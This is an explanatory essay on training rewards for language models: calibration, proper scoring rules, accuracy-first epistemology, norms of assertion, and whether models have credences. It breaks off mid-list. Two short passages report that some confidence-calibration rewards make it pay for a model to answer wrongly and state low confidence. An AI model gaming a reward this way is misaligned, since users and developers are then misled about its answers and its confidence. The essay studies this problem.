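# Should rewards for language models score internal credences or stated answers?

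## What a reward for a language model can score

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers train a model by scoring it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the score. When the answer to a question is uncertain, developers can score how confident the model is or what it writes. Philosophers similarly distinguish a credence, which is the state of being confident in a claim to some degree between 0 and 1, from an assertion, which is the act of putting a claim forward as true.

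Suppose a question has exactly two candidate answers, A and B, such as two possible years for the signing of a treaty, and a model has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. (Whether models have credences at all is disputed. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use credence as a standard of comparison without assuming that any real model meets it.) A reward could score at least four things here.

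### Four things to score

One thing a reward can score is the generation distribution, the probabilities with which the model produces each answer under sampling. Sampling draws each next word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can produce A on one run and B on the next. Matta and colleagues point out that if we ask a question a hundred times, get sixty As and take 0.6 as the model's credence in A, we assume that the shares of sampled answers equal the credences. They call this assumption sampling faithfulness. It isn't guaranteed to hold, because the randomness in the samples comes from how words are drawn, while a credence of 0.6 is about how likely A is to be true. A person who thinks A is slightly more likely than B will answer A every time, and a model may do the same.

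A readout is a confidence computed directly from the probabilities of particular tokens (words or pieces of words), without sampling any text. After the model has answered A, a program can add a question about whether A is true and look up the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. If these are 0.45 and 0.30, and the rest is spread over other words, the readout is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. With multiple-choice questions, a program can read the probabilities of the option letters. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that for the largest models tested, and in a suitable format, these probabilities tended to match how often the options were right.

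The model can also write down its confidence, as in "A, and I am 60% sure" or "probably A". It samples this stated confidence like any other text.

The remaining option is to score the answer itself, which may be A, B or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that if a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best response. A penalty for wrong answers can make it the best response.

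These four can disagree for the same model on the same question. The model might produce A on 95 of 100 runs, give a readout of 0.6 and write that it is certain. A reward that corrects one may leave the others unchanged.

### Two ways of training

In next-word training, a developer takes human-written text and penalises the model at each position by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If the text continues with A, our model's penalty is −ln 0.6, about 0.51; if it continues with B, the penalty is −ln 0.4, about 0.92. The developer calculates the penalty from the model's probabilities, without sampling a word from the model.

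Reinforcement learning scores finished outputs. The model samples a response, a checker or human rater gives it a numerical reward, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) formally states the aim as maximising the reward averaged over questions and sampled outputs. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, training usually uses the correctness-only reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

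The two-answer example shows how that reward affects the generation distribution. Suppose A is right in 60% of cases like this one. A model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.6. A model that answers A on 60% of runs and B on 40% gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The reward therefore favours always answering A, and a count of sampled answers would then suggest complete certainty in A when the evidence supports only 0.6.

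### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency. In the standard illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. Formally, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

A single answer is either right or wrong, so calibration can only be measured over many answers. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. If a model gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 35 right, and 50 answers at 0.5 and gets 25 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

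A low ECE can be easy to achieve. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 0.6 to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Matta and colleagues also note that a model can be well calibrated on a whole benchmark but badly calibrated on any given part of it.

A model that always reports 0.6 lacks discrimination, the degree to which correct answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 when every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Suppose a second model is also right on 60 questions out of 100, but gives 50 answers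 at 0.9 (45 right) and 50 at 0.3 (15 right). Both models have an ECE of zero, but the constant model has an AUROC of 0.5 and the second has an AUROC of about 0.81.

The choice of what to score can make a difference of that size within one model. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen reasoning model factual questions and estimated its confidence by three methods. The number the model wrote down had an AUROC of 0.56, a true-or-false readout had 0.60, and agreement among sixteen sampled answers had 0.83. The order could differ for other models or questions, but the phrase "the model's confidence" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

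### Scores that reward an honest probability

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so rewarding each answer separately requires a different formula, such as a scoring rule. A scoring rule takes a reported probability and an outcome and returns a penalty. (Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better, which turns the penalty into a reward.) Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. A rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their own probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

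The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster with credence 0.6 in A who reports $x$ expects a penalty of

$$0.6(1-x)^2 + 0.4x^2 = (x-0.6)^2 + 0.24,$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.6$ and nowhere else. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, use the same credence to show what a small exaggeration costs: reporting 0.65 raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

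If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, its expected value is $0.6(1-x) + 0.4x = 0.6 - 0.2x$. This falls as $x$ rises, so a forecaster who thinks A only somewhat likelier than B does best by reporting 1, as if A were certain. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) gives the general result that the expected absolute penalty is linear in the report, so the rule is not proper.

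The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability reported for what actually happened. It is strictly proper, and next-word training uses the same penalty. The zero–one score is 1 if the reported probability is on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because for a given outcome it gives the same penalty to any two forecasts on the same side of one half.

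| Report for A, at credence 0.6 | Brier | Logarithmic | Zero–one | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.754 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.673 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.2425 | 0.678 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The zero–one column matters for language models because a correctness-only reward has the same limitation. It gives the choice of A the same score however narrowly the model favored A.

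A strictly proper score also measures discrimination. The constant model above has an average Brier score of 0.24, and the model that separates its answers into 0.9 and 0.3 has 0.15, although both have the same ECE.

### Which object, against what, by what route

The question of whether rewards should score credences or answers combines three questions: what is scored, what it is compared with, and how the training signal reaches it. These choices are largely independent. For example, a stated confidence could be compared with any of several standards.

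A reward can score more than one thing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term for the stated confidence to the usual point for a correct answer. However, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some rewards of this kind give a model an incentive to answer wrongly and report low confidence.

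A reward can judge a statement against the facts, against the model's own credence, or by its effect on a reader. In the treaty example, suppose the model writes "probably A, 60%" and the right answer turns out to be B. Judged against the facts, the statement incurs a Brier penalty of 0.36. Judged against the model's credence, which was also 0.6, it is perfectly accurate. If someone read "probably A", came away with a probability of 0.8 for A and was scored on that forecast, the penalty would be 0.64.

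Over the long run, scoring against the facts and scoring against the model's own state also lead to different stated confidences. Suppose the model is right only 45% of the time when its credence is 0.6. A Brier reward computed from real outcomes moves its stated confidence toward 0.45, while a reward for faithful uncertainty, meaning agreement between the stated confidence and an internal signal, keeps it at 0.6. The textbook account of proper scoring hides this difference because it has forecasters compute the expected penalty with their own probabilities, whereas training averages over actual outcomes. Training therefore teaches the model to report a confidence that fits the outcomes, which need not reveal a credence it had beforehand.

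How a score changes a model's weights depends on whether it is a differentiable loss or a scalar reward. A differentiable loss varies smoothly with the weights, so calculus gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the loss. A scalar reward is a single number attached to a finished output. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* how this affects training on stated confidence. Once a model has sampled the numeral "0.9", a tiny change in the weights alters how likely that numeral was but leaves the numeral itself at 0.9, so there is no gradient through the numeral. Training can only make "0.9" more or less probable, and it estimates which to do from noisy samples.

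When a readout gives A a confidence of 0.6, the slope of the Brier penalty with respect to that confidence is −0.8 if A proves right and +1.2 if A proves wrong. If A proves right 60% of the time, these slopes average to zero, so the penalty produces no net change in a readout that already matches the frequencies.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) observes that when the trainer knows the right label, a direct scoring rule reaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning without the sampling noise. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when the trainer can observe only the result of the action taken. For example, if a clerk sends a letter to the wrong department, the outcome shows that the choice was wrong but not which department was right.

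### What the person relying on the answer sees

A program that consumes a model's output can use a readout of the model's confidence, for example to pass every answer below 0.7 to a human expert, but a person using a chat window sees only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models' internal confidence and people's judgments distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence computed from the models' token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the default explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting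 errors. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones.

People take statements without hedges as confident assertions, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that participants relied on answers with openly confident wording about 65% of the time.

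*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), a philosophical essay, describes an invented case in which calibration does not help the reader. A model answers fifty trivia questions with an internal confidence of 0.7 and gets thirty-five right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it phrases every reply as "The answer is X", so a reader who trusts the replies is wrong 30% of the time, with no warning on any of them. Scoring the model's internal confidence would not fix this, because that confidence is already calibrated.

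Steyvers and colleagues also collected reactions to explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy than before, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to choose an answer themselves, their choices were no more accurate.

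## Judging a state of confidence and judging an assertion

Philosophers use scoring rules to ask what makes a credence itself good or bad, whether or not anyone reports it. According to accuracy-first epistemology, the basic virtue of a credence is accuracy, which means being high for true claims and low for false ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces arguments of this kind back to decision theory. Epistemic utility theorists defend a rule for believing by the accuracy of the credences it leads people to hold, much as decision theorists defend a rule for choosing by the value of what it leads people to choose.

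### The accuracy argument for probabilities

James Joyce published the best-known argument of this kind in 1998. He concluded that credences should obey the laws of probability. In the treaty example, exactly one of the years A and B is right, so the two credences should add up to 1.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B, where A and B can't both be true. These credences add up to 1.2, so the pair is incoherent. We can measure the pair's error by adding the Brier penalties for the two claims, then compare that total with the total for the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4.

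| Credences in A and B | Error if A is right | Error if B is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The coherent pair has less error whichever year is right, so the holder of the incoherent pair can see the fault without knowing anything about the treaty. Joyce proved that, for measures of error meeting certain conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with less error whatever the truth is.

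Under the Brier score, no other pair of credences has a lower error than a coherent pair in both outcomes. For example, because the Brier score is strictly proper, the pair 0.6 and 0.4 has the lowest average error when we weight the outcomes 0.6 and 0.4. A pair with a lower error in both outcomes would also have a lower average error, so no such pair exists.

The argument depends on how we measure error. If we use absolute differences instead of squares, the pair 0.7 and 0.5 has an error of 0.8 if A is right and 1.2 if B is right. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 has the same errors, and every other coherent pair does worse in one of the outcomes. The absolute measure meets the natural requirement that moving credences closer to the truth should reduce error, so that requirement alone isn't enough to support the argument. Strict propriety is enough, as Predd and colleagues showed for a wide class of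 scores. But under a strictly proper score, every coherent set of credences has the best expected score when the expectation is calculated from those same credences, and a critic can reply that such a measure favors probabilities by design.

Coherence is also a weak requirement, because credences of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B are coherent even if all the evidence supports A.

### The children in the summerhouse

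The treaty's date doesn't depend on anyone's confidence about it. In 2013 Hilary Greaves asked what happens to the accuracy argument when the facts do depend on the credence. Konek and Levinstein (2019) set out to answer her hardest case in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*.

Emily is walking through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten has a $1 - x/2$ chance of coming out to play. Emily has to settle on credences about the child she can see and about each of the other ten.

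If she believes her eyes, $x$ is 1 and each of the ten children has a one-half chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 per child whatever happens, or 2.5 in total. If she can somehow bring her credence in the visible child down to 0, all ten will certainly come out. She can then be certain, correctly, that each will come out, and her only error is the 1 point for denying that there is a child in front of her.

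For values in between, if Emily's credences about the ten match their chances, her expected total error is

$$(1-x)^2 + 10 \cdot \frac{x}{2}\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right) = 1 + 3x - 1.5x^2,$$

which rises all the way from 1 at $x = 0$ to 2.5 at $x = 1$. An Emily who cared only about total accuracy would therefore adopt one certainly false belief. She doesn't need as many as ten children for this. With four in the summerhouse the total is 1 whatever she believes, and with five or more the denial pays.

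Konek and Levinstein note that this bribe works only on some measures, but that a similar case can be constructed for any measure. The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty for a credence of 0 in something true, but Emily can still reduce her expected penalty from about 6.93 to about 4.16 by lowering her credence in the visible child to 0.05.

Almost everyone agrees that Emily would be irrational to deny what she plainly sees. Greaves took the case to show that an accuracy-first theory implies some irrational beliefs are rational.

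### States and acts

Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's argument conflates how well a set of credences fits the world with how much accuracy Emily would produce by adopting it. The table gives the expected total error of three sets of credences in the situation where Emily trusts her eyes (middle column) and the situation where she denies what she sees (right-hand column).

| Credences | Each of the ten comes out with chance ½ | All ten come out |
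|---|---|---|
| 1 for the visible child, ½ for each of the others | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 for the visible child, 1 for each of the others | 6 | 1 |
| 1 for all eleven | 5 | 0 |

To evaluate an act, we compare the penalties Emily would end up with. Denying the child is better, with a penalty of 1 against 2.5 for trusting her eyes. To evaluate a state, we hold the situation fixed and compare credences within one column. Trusting her eyes is best in the middle column, and certainty about all eleven children is best in the right-hand column. The denier can see that this certainty would fit the world better than her own credences do. But she can't lower her penalty by adopting it, because if she believed in the visible child again, the chance for each of the others would return to one half. In both columns, the best-fitting state includes full confidence in the visible child.

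In symbols, let $I(p,w)$ be the error of credences $p$ in a possible world $w$. The expected errors are

$$\text{state: } \sum_w c(w)\,I(p,w), \qquad \text{act: } \sum_w c_p(w)\,I(p,w),$$

where $c(w)$ is Emily's present credence in $w$ and $c_p(w)$ is how likely $w$ would be if she adopted $p$.

Konek and Levinstein think that only the evaluation of states bears on whether a belief is rational. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are supposed to fit the world. Konek and Levinstein also point out that almost anything can be rated by the accuracy it produces, including building a particle collider or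 reading your sister's diary. Someone who leaves the diary closed may miss out on true beliefs, but that doesn't make them epistemically irrational.

Konek and Levinstein need an additional principle to reach their verdict in Emily's case. Once she denies that the child is there, her state looks perfectly accurate by her own credences, because she is certain of everything she believes. They therefore require her to estimate accuracy using the chances she knows from her evidence when these differ from her credences. They admit that this principle isn't fully general, because a mind-reader could reward false beliefs about the chances. So the state/act distinction isn't enough to fault the denier without a further requirement to respect the evidence.

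Jennifer Carr's objection concerns the motive for accuracy arguments, which are attractive because they present the rules of rational belief as means to accurate belief. If the rules sometimes require credences that Emily knows will be less accurate than others she could have had, they no longer look like means to that end. Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy. You could make sure that your partner loves her birthday present by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks, but that would be the wrong way to match the gift to her desires, because you would be changing her desires to fit the gift. Rational belief, similarly, aims at accuracy by fitting the mind to the world.

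The analogy makes the distinction intuitive, but accepting it means granting part of Carr's point. If accuracy has to come about in the right way, then accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, and we need an explanation of why it matters how accuracy comes about.

Philosophers also disagree about cases in which no credence passes. Suppose Alice's boss will certainly promote her if her credence in being promoted is below one half, and certainly won't otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she knows that a different one would fit the facts better. Konek and Levinstein accept that Alice is bound to be irrational, and compare her with someone choosing between two buttons when whichever one she prefers always pays less. Philosophers who think that rationality must always be possible will count this against the theory.

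The distinction matters for training because a reward computed from outcomes evaluates acts, even if its formula is a proper scoring rule. In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success always equals his confidence $x$ that he will succeed. Judged as a state, any confidence is fine, since it matches the chance. But his expected Brier penalty is $x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 at $x = 0.5$ and 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. A trainer who penalised Bob's error over many jumps would therefore push him towards certainty that he will succeed or certainty that he will fail.

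The model's confidence can't change the treaty's date, so this problem doesn't arise there. It can arise when a model chooses the answer whose correctness it then rates. Under some rewards, the model gains by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating low confidence in it, much as Emily gains by denying the child she can see.

### What a speaker needs in order to assert something

An assertion is an act, so we can judge it by its results, such as whether the listener ends up better informed. Philosophers of language also ask what position a speaker must be in for an assertion to be proper.

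G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that there is something absurd about saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though it could be raining without the speaker believing it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, give the usual explanation. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing or knowing it, and the second half contradicts that. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words aloud from a worksheet.

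The explanation does not specify what a speaker needs in order to assert something properly. Under the belief norm, people should assert only what they believe, and under the justification norm, only what they have proper justification for. Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm is stricter, since it requires people to assert only what they know.

A common argument for the knowledge norm uses a lottery. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and the organisers have drawn the winner but not announced it. Your credence that a friend's ticket has lost should be 0.999999. It would still be odd to tell her flatly "Your ticket lost", and a natural explanation is that you don't know it. If that's right, no credence short of 1, however high, is enough by itself for a flat assertion.

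The main difficulty for the knowledge norm is justified mistakes. Someone who repeats a misprinted date from a reliable encyclopedia doesn't know the date, so she breaks the norm, but it's hard to see what she should have done differently. Defenders usually reply that she broke it blamelessly. The justification norm avoids the problem by allowing her assertion.

Zheng and colleagues use the example of a glass skywalk to separate justification from belief. A visitor has seen the inspection results and watched many people cross safely, yet she keeps stepping back because she expects the glass to give way. She may say that the skywalk is safe under the justification norm but not under the belief norm, because she doesn't believe it.

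### One credence, several things to say

A speaker with a credence of 0.6 in A doesn't know that A is the right year, so the knowledge norm forbids her from asserting "A" without a hedge. The justification norm probably does too, since her evidence leaves a 40% chance of error. Whether the belief norm allows the assertion depends on how much confidence belief requires, which philosophers dispute.

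She could say "It's probably A" instead. Sarah Moss has argued that people can both assert and know probabilistic contents. On this view "probably A" is a full assertion with its own content, and the speaker can meet the knowledge norm for it without knowing that A is right. This makes hedges harder to grade, because to check a single hedge we need to look at the evidence behind it. If the year turns out to be B, that alone doesn't show that "probably A" was improper, since the evidence may have favoured A. And a speaker who says "probably A" on a whim asserts it improperly even if A is right.

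A guess is judged by a different standard again. Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that a good guess trades accuracy against informativeness. An example in DeVilling's essay *The Polite Liar* shows why both are needed. A student asks what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations. The model assigns 40% probability to invasions by the Sea Peoples, 30% to climate change, 20% to a breakdown of interlinked economies and 10% to other causes.

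If only accuracy counted, the best guess would be "one of those", which is certain to be true but gives the student no information. Suppose instead that a true answer scores more when it is more specific, for example 1 point for leaving all four options open, 1.5 for three, 2 for two and 3 for one (the right values depend on what the student needs). The expected scores for the likeliest answer of each size are then 1, 1.35, 1.4 and 1.2, so the best guess is "the Sea Peoples or climate change". If naming a single cause correctly scores 5 points, the expected score for doing so rises to 2 and the best guess becomes "the Sea Peoples". The model gives that answer only a 40% probability, so a good guess can be something that the guesser doesn't believe.

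The stakes and the listener's options matter too. Suppose again that the speaker has a credence of 0.6 in A, and that a correct date is worth 1 point to the listener and no answer is worth 0.

| Situation | "A" | "Probably A" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiz with no penalty for errors, where hedges don't count | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| An editor loses 1 point by printing a wrong date, and checks hedged answers at a cost of 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
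| A listener loses 3 points by using a wrong date, can't check it, and will act on either wording | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

In the quiz the speaker should guess. With the editor she should hedge, because the hedge prompts a check that finds the right date. In the last case she should say nothing. Her credence is the same each time, so we can't tell from her credence alone which response was right.

This calculation also leaves out whether an answer is a guess or an assertion. In the quiz everyone understands "A" as a guess, but the same word in an encyclopedia would be an assertion, and the knowledge norm would apply. A reward that compares only the words with an answer key treats both cases alike.

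### Standards for what an AI system states

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues argued for standards on what AI systems state rather than on what they believe. One practical advantage is that a regulator or customer can compare a statement with the facts without access to the system's internals and without first settling whether it has beliefs or credences. Such standards also cover the harm that matters most to listeners, which is being misled by a false statement, whether or not the system "believed" it.

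Truth is a crude test for a single uncertain statement. If a model with a credence of 0.6 in A says "A" without hedging and A is right, the statement passes, although the model was lucky. Over many statements the luck averages out. If a well-calibrated model gives unhedged answers to 1,000 questions at a confidence of 0.6, about 400 will be false, so the model would fail a test that limits the rate of false statements.

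A model could also meet such a limit by hardly ever answering, or by putting "probably" in front of everything. A workable standard therefore has to give some credit for useful answers and test hedges separately. We also can't learn from a statement-based standard why a system said something false, because an honestly mistaken system and one that misreports its own internal estimate can produce the same sentence. The difference doesn't matter much for compensating the person who relied on the sentence, but a developer would need to fix different things in the two systems.

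DeVilling also evaluates outputs without attributing mental states to models, but disagrees with judging them on truth alone. In another of the essay's examples, a model with 60% confidence says that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712. DeVilling objects to the unqualified wording and wants rewards to penalise overconfident assertions even when they are correct. DeVilling compares the model to a doctor who is 60% confident in a diagnosis and tells the patient "You definitely have X". Even if the doctor's confidence is perfectly calibrated across patients, the statement misinforms this patient about how sure the doctor is.

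The essay's core claim, that calibration places no limit on the words a model uses, is sound, and the trivia example shows this without an experiment. The essay's account of the cause is weaker. DeVilling blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. According to the essay, raters like fluent and confident answers, so the reward does nothing to encourage truth. This is overstated, because raters can mark down mistakes they notice, and correctness-only rewards don't depend on raters' impressions at all. The essay presents no experiments of its own, and its argument is mainly about rewards from human raters.

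DeVilling's proposed remedy is to match the strength of an assertion to the evidence for it, using the ratio

$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]},$$

where confidence means how strongly the answer is worded. A value near 1 is supposed to show that wording and evidence match. The essay concedes that nobody yet has a good measure of evidence support. There is also a problem with the formula if we average over many answers. Suppose that a model words one answer at a strength of 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.3, and another at 0.3 when the evidence supports 0.9. Both averages are 0.6, so the ratio is exactly 1, although both answers are badly worded. Averaging the gap for each answer separately would avoid this.

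### Do language models grasp the link between assertion and belief?

Zheng and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test whether language models understand what an assertion requires of a speaker. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. The models judged whether statements by an imaginary speaker, Robin, made sense. Robin made 200 claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and followed each with "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't".

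Overall, the models accepted the Moorean sentences less often than the ordinary ones and more often than the contradictions, which matches how people rank them. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make them more acceptable, so the models weren't just responding to familiar wording.

The researchers then put the same sentence in a different situation, in which Robin's teacher asks her to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment, so "The side gate is closed" is no longer her own assertion. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. This is good evidence that the models' judgments depend on whether Robin is asserting something.

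A further experiment tested whether the models reach these judgments by predicting what a speaker would say. The models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each of twelve situations. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given that she had said a particular sentence. If a model interprets Robin's sentences using its own predictions of what speakers would say, the two sets of ratings should be consistent.

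As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models came closest to the belief norm. In the skywalk case, they would have Robin say that the skywalk is not safe, because that is what she believes, despite her evidence. Most of them would not have her say the Moorean sentence "It is safe, but I don't believe that". As listeners, however, they accepted that Robin might have said it in the same situation. Where a model would not use the Moorean sentence as a speaker, it still considered the sentence possible as a listener in 2% to 34% of cases, depending on the model family. With reasoning on, this rose to 27% to 58%.

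Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and don't derive it from what speakers need. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning traces, which supports this conclusion, but the researchers warn that such traces may not show how a model reached its answer. The mismatch also has another possible reading. Under the study's own analysis, which uses the justification norm, the Moorean sentence is acceptable in the skywalk case. On this reading, the listeners judged that case correctly, and the conflict arises because the speakers followed a different norm.

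The study used English template sentences and mostly small or medium-sized models, so larger models may do better. Its questions were also all about Robin, so they didn't test the models' own assertions. A model can correctly judge that Robin shouldn't assert what she doesn't believe and still answer "A" without qualification when its own confidence in A is 0.6.

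## Whether language models have credences that a reward could reach

To reward a model for matching its words to its own confidence, a developer has to know what that confidence is. Researchers often write as if they can measure it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They think it's plausible that the models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Even if the models do, they argue, the usual measurements may not track them.

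### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Suppose a researcher reports that a model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Keeling and Street point out that researchers attribute confidence to models on subjects such as films and medicine, and most of those claims aren't about word order. This counts against reading the report as shorthand for a claim about which word the model expects next.

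The 75% could also be a number that engineers extract from the model and tune until it's calibrated, whether or not it reflects any inner state. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers say they want honest models, and warn that a model could become calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the number can differ from the confidence behind it.

This argument is about what researchers mean, but some of them don't need the number to be a credence. An engineer, for example, might use it only to decide which answers a human should check.

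### Whether the credences exist

On the literal reading, a credence is a mental state that helps cause behaviour, in a model as in a person. The most promising argument that models have such states is that these states would explain what models can do. For example, a model that finds its way through a maze described in text, then describes the layout, may have degrees of confidence about where things are. Keeling and Street consider this inference premature, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability.

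Better evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes can tell true statements from false ones better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street note that this doesn't establish belief. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could succeed in the same way. A belief-like state also needn't be a credence, because it might not come in degrees.

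Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raise a different obstacle in *Are Language Models Rational?*, arguing that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a daydream can be false without being defective. Carrying information is therefore not enough to make a state a belief, just as tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing about it.

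Next-word training on ordinary text shapes a model's internal states to help predict that text, including its errors. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Later training in which human raters reward truthful answers can change that by making truth part of what the internal states are for. The researchers admit that the connection to truth is imperfect, because raters reward what they themselves believe.

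If this account is right, a reward can help create the beliefs a developer hopes to measure. The account depends on the idea that a state's training history determines what the state is for. Someone who thinks only the state's present role matters could say that a model already has beliefs if it relies on accurate information about the world to predict text.

### Defining credence by assent and dissent

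Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to calculate a credence from next-word probabilities. We ask the model "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "sure" or "indeed". We do the same for every way of dissenting. The credence is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)},$$

where $as(p)$ and $ds(p)$ are the two totals.

Suppose we ask a model whether A is the year of the treaty. It assigns probability 0.42 to "yes", 0.06 to other ways of saying yes, 0.30 to "no" and 0.02 to other ways of saying no. The remaining 0.20 goes to replies that do neither, such as refusals. We exclude those replies, so the credence is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6. A simpler version counts only "yes" and "no", and gives 0.42 / 0.72, or about 0.58. Both readouts have the same form as the true-or-false readout.

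Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula and reject it. The formula sensibly ignores replies like "triangle", which express no attitude to the claim, but it also ignores "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "unlikely", 0.06 to "yes" and 0.04 to "no", the formula gives it a credence of 0.6 in a claim that it usually calls unlikely.

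Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedges so that they can ask whether a model's hedges fit its credence. We couldn't check that if the hedges helped determine the credence. That's a good reason to keep the two apart, but it doesn't make the ratio accurate when hedges take up most of the probability. If we forced the model to answer "yes" or "no", we'd be measuring its response to a different prompt, or measuring a modified model.

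The formula can also produce two credences in one claim, because a model may give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Hofweber and colleagues limit their proposal to revealed belief, that is, belief that shows in the model's answers. The proposal fails for a model that has learned to lie.

These objections matter more if the formula measures a credence that exists independently of it. If the formula defines the credence, its result can't be wrong, but we'd still have to find out whether that result has the properties we expect of a credence, such as predicting how the model acts.

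### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's internal representations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like:

- Accuracy: it should generally be right about matters on which we expect the model to be informed.
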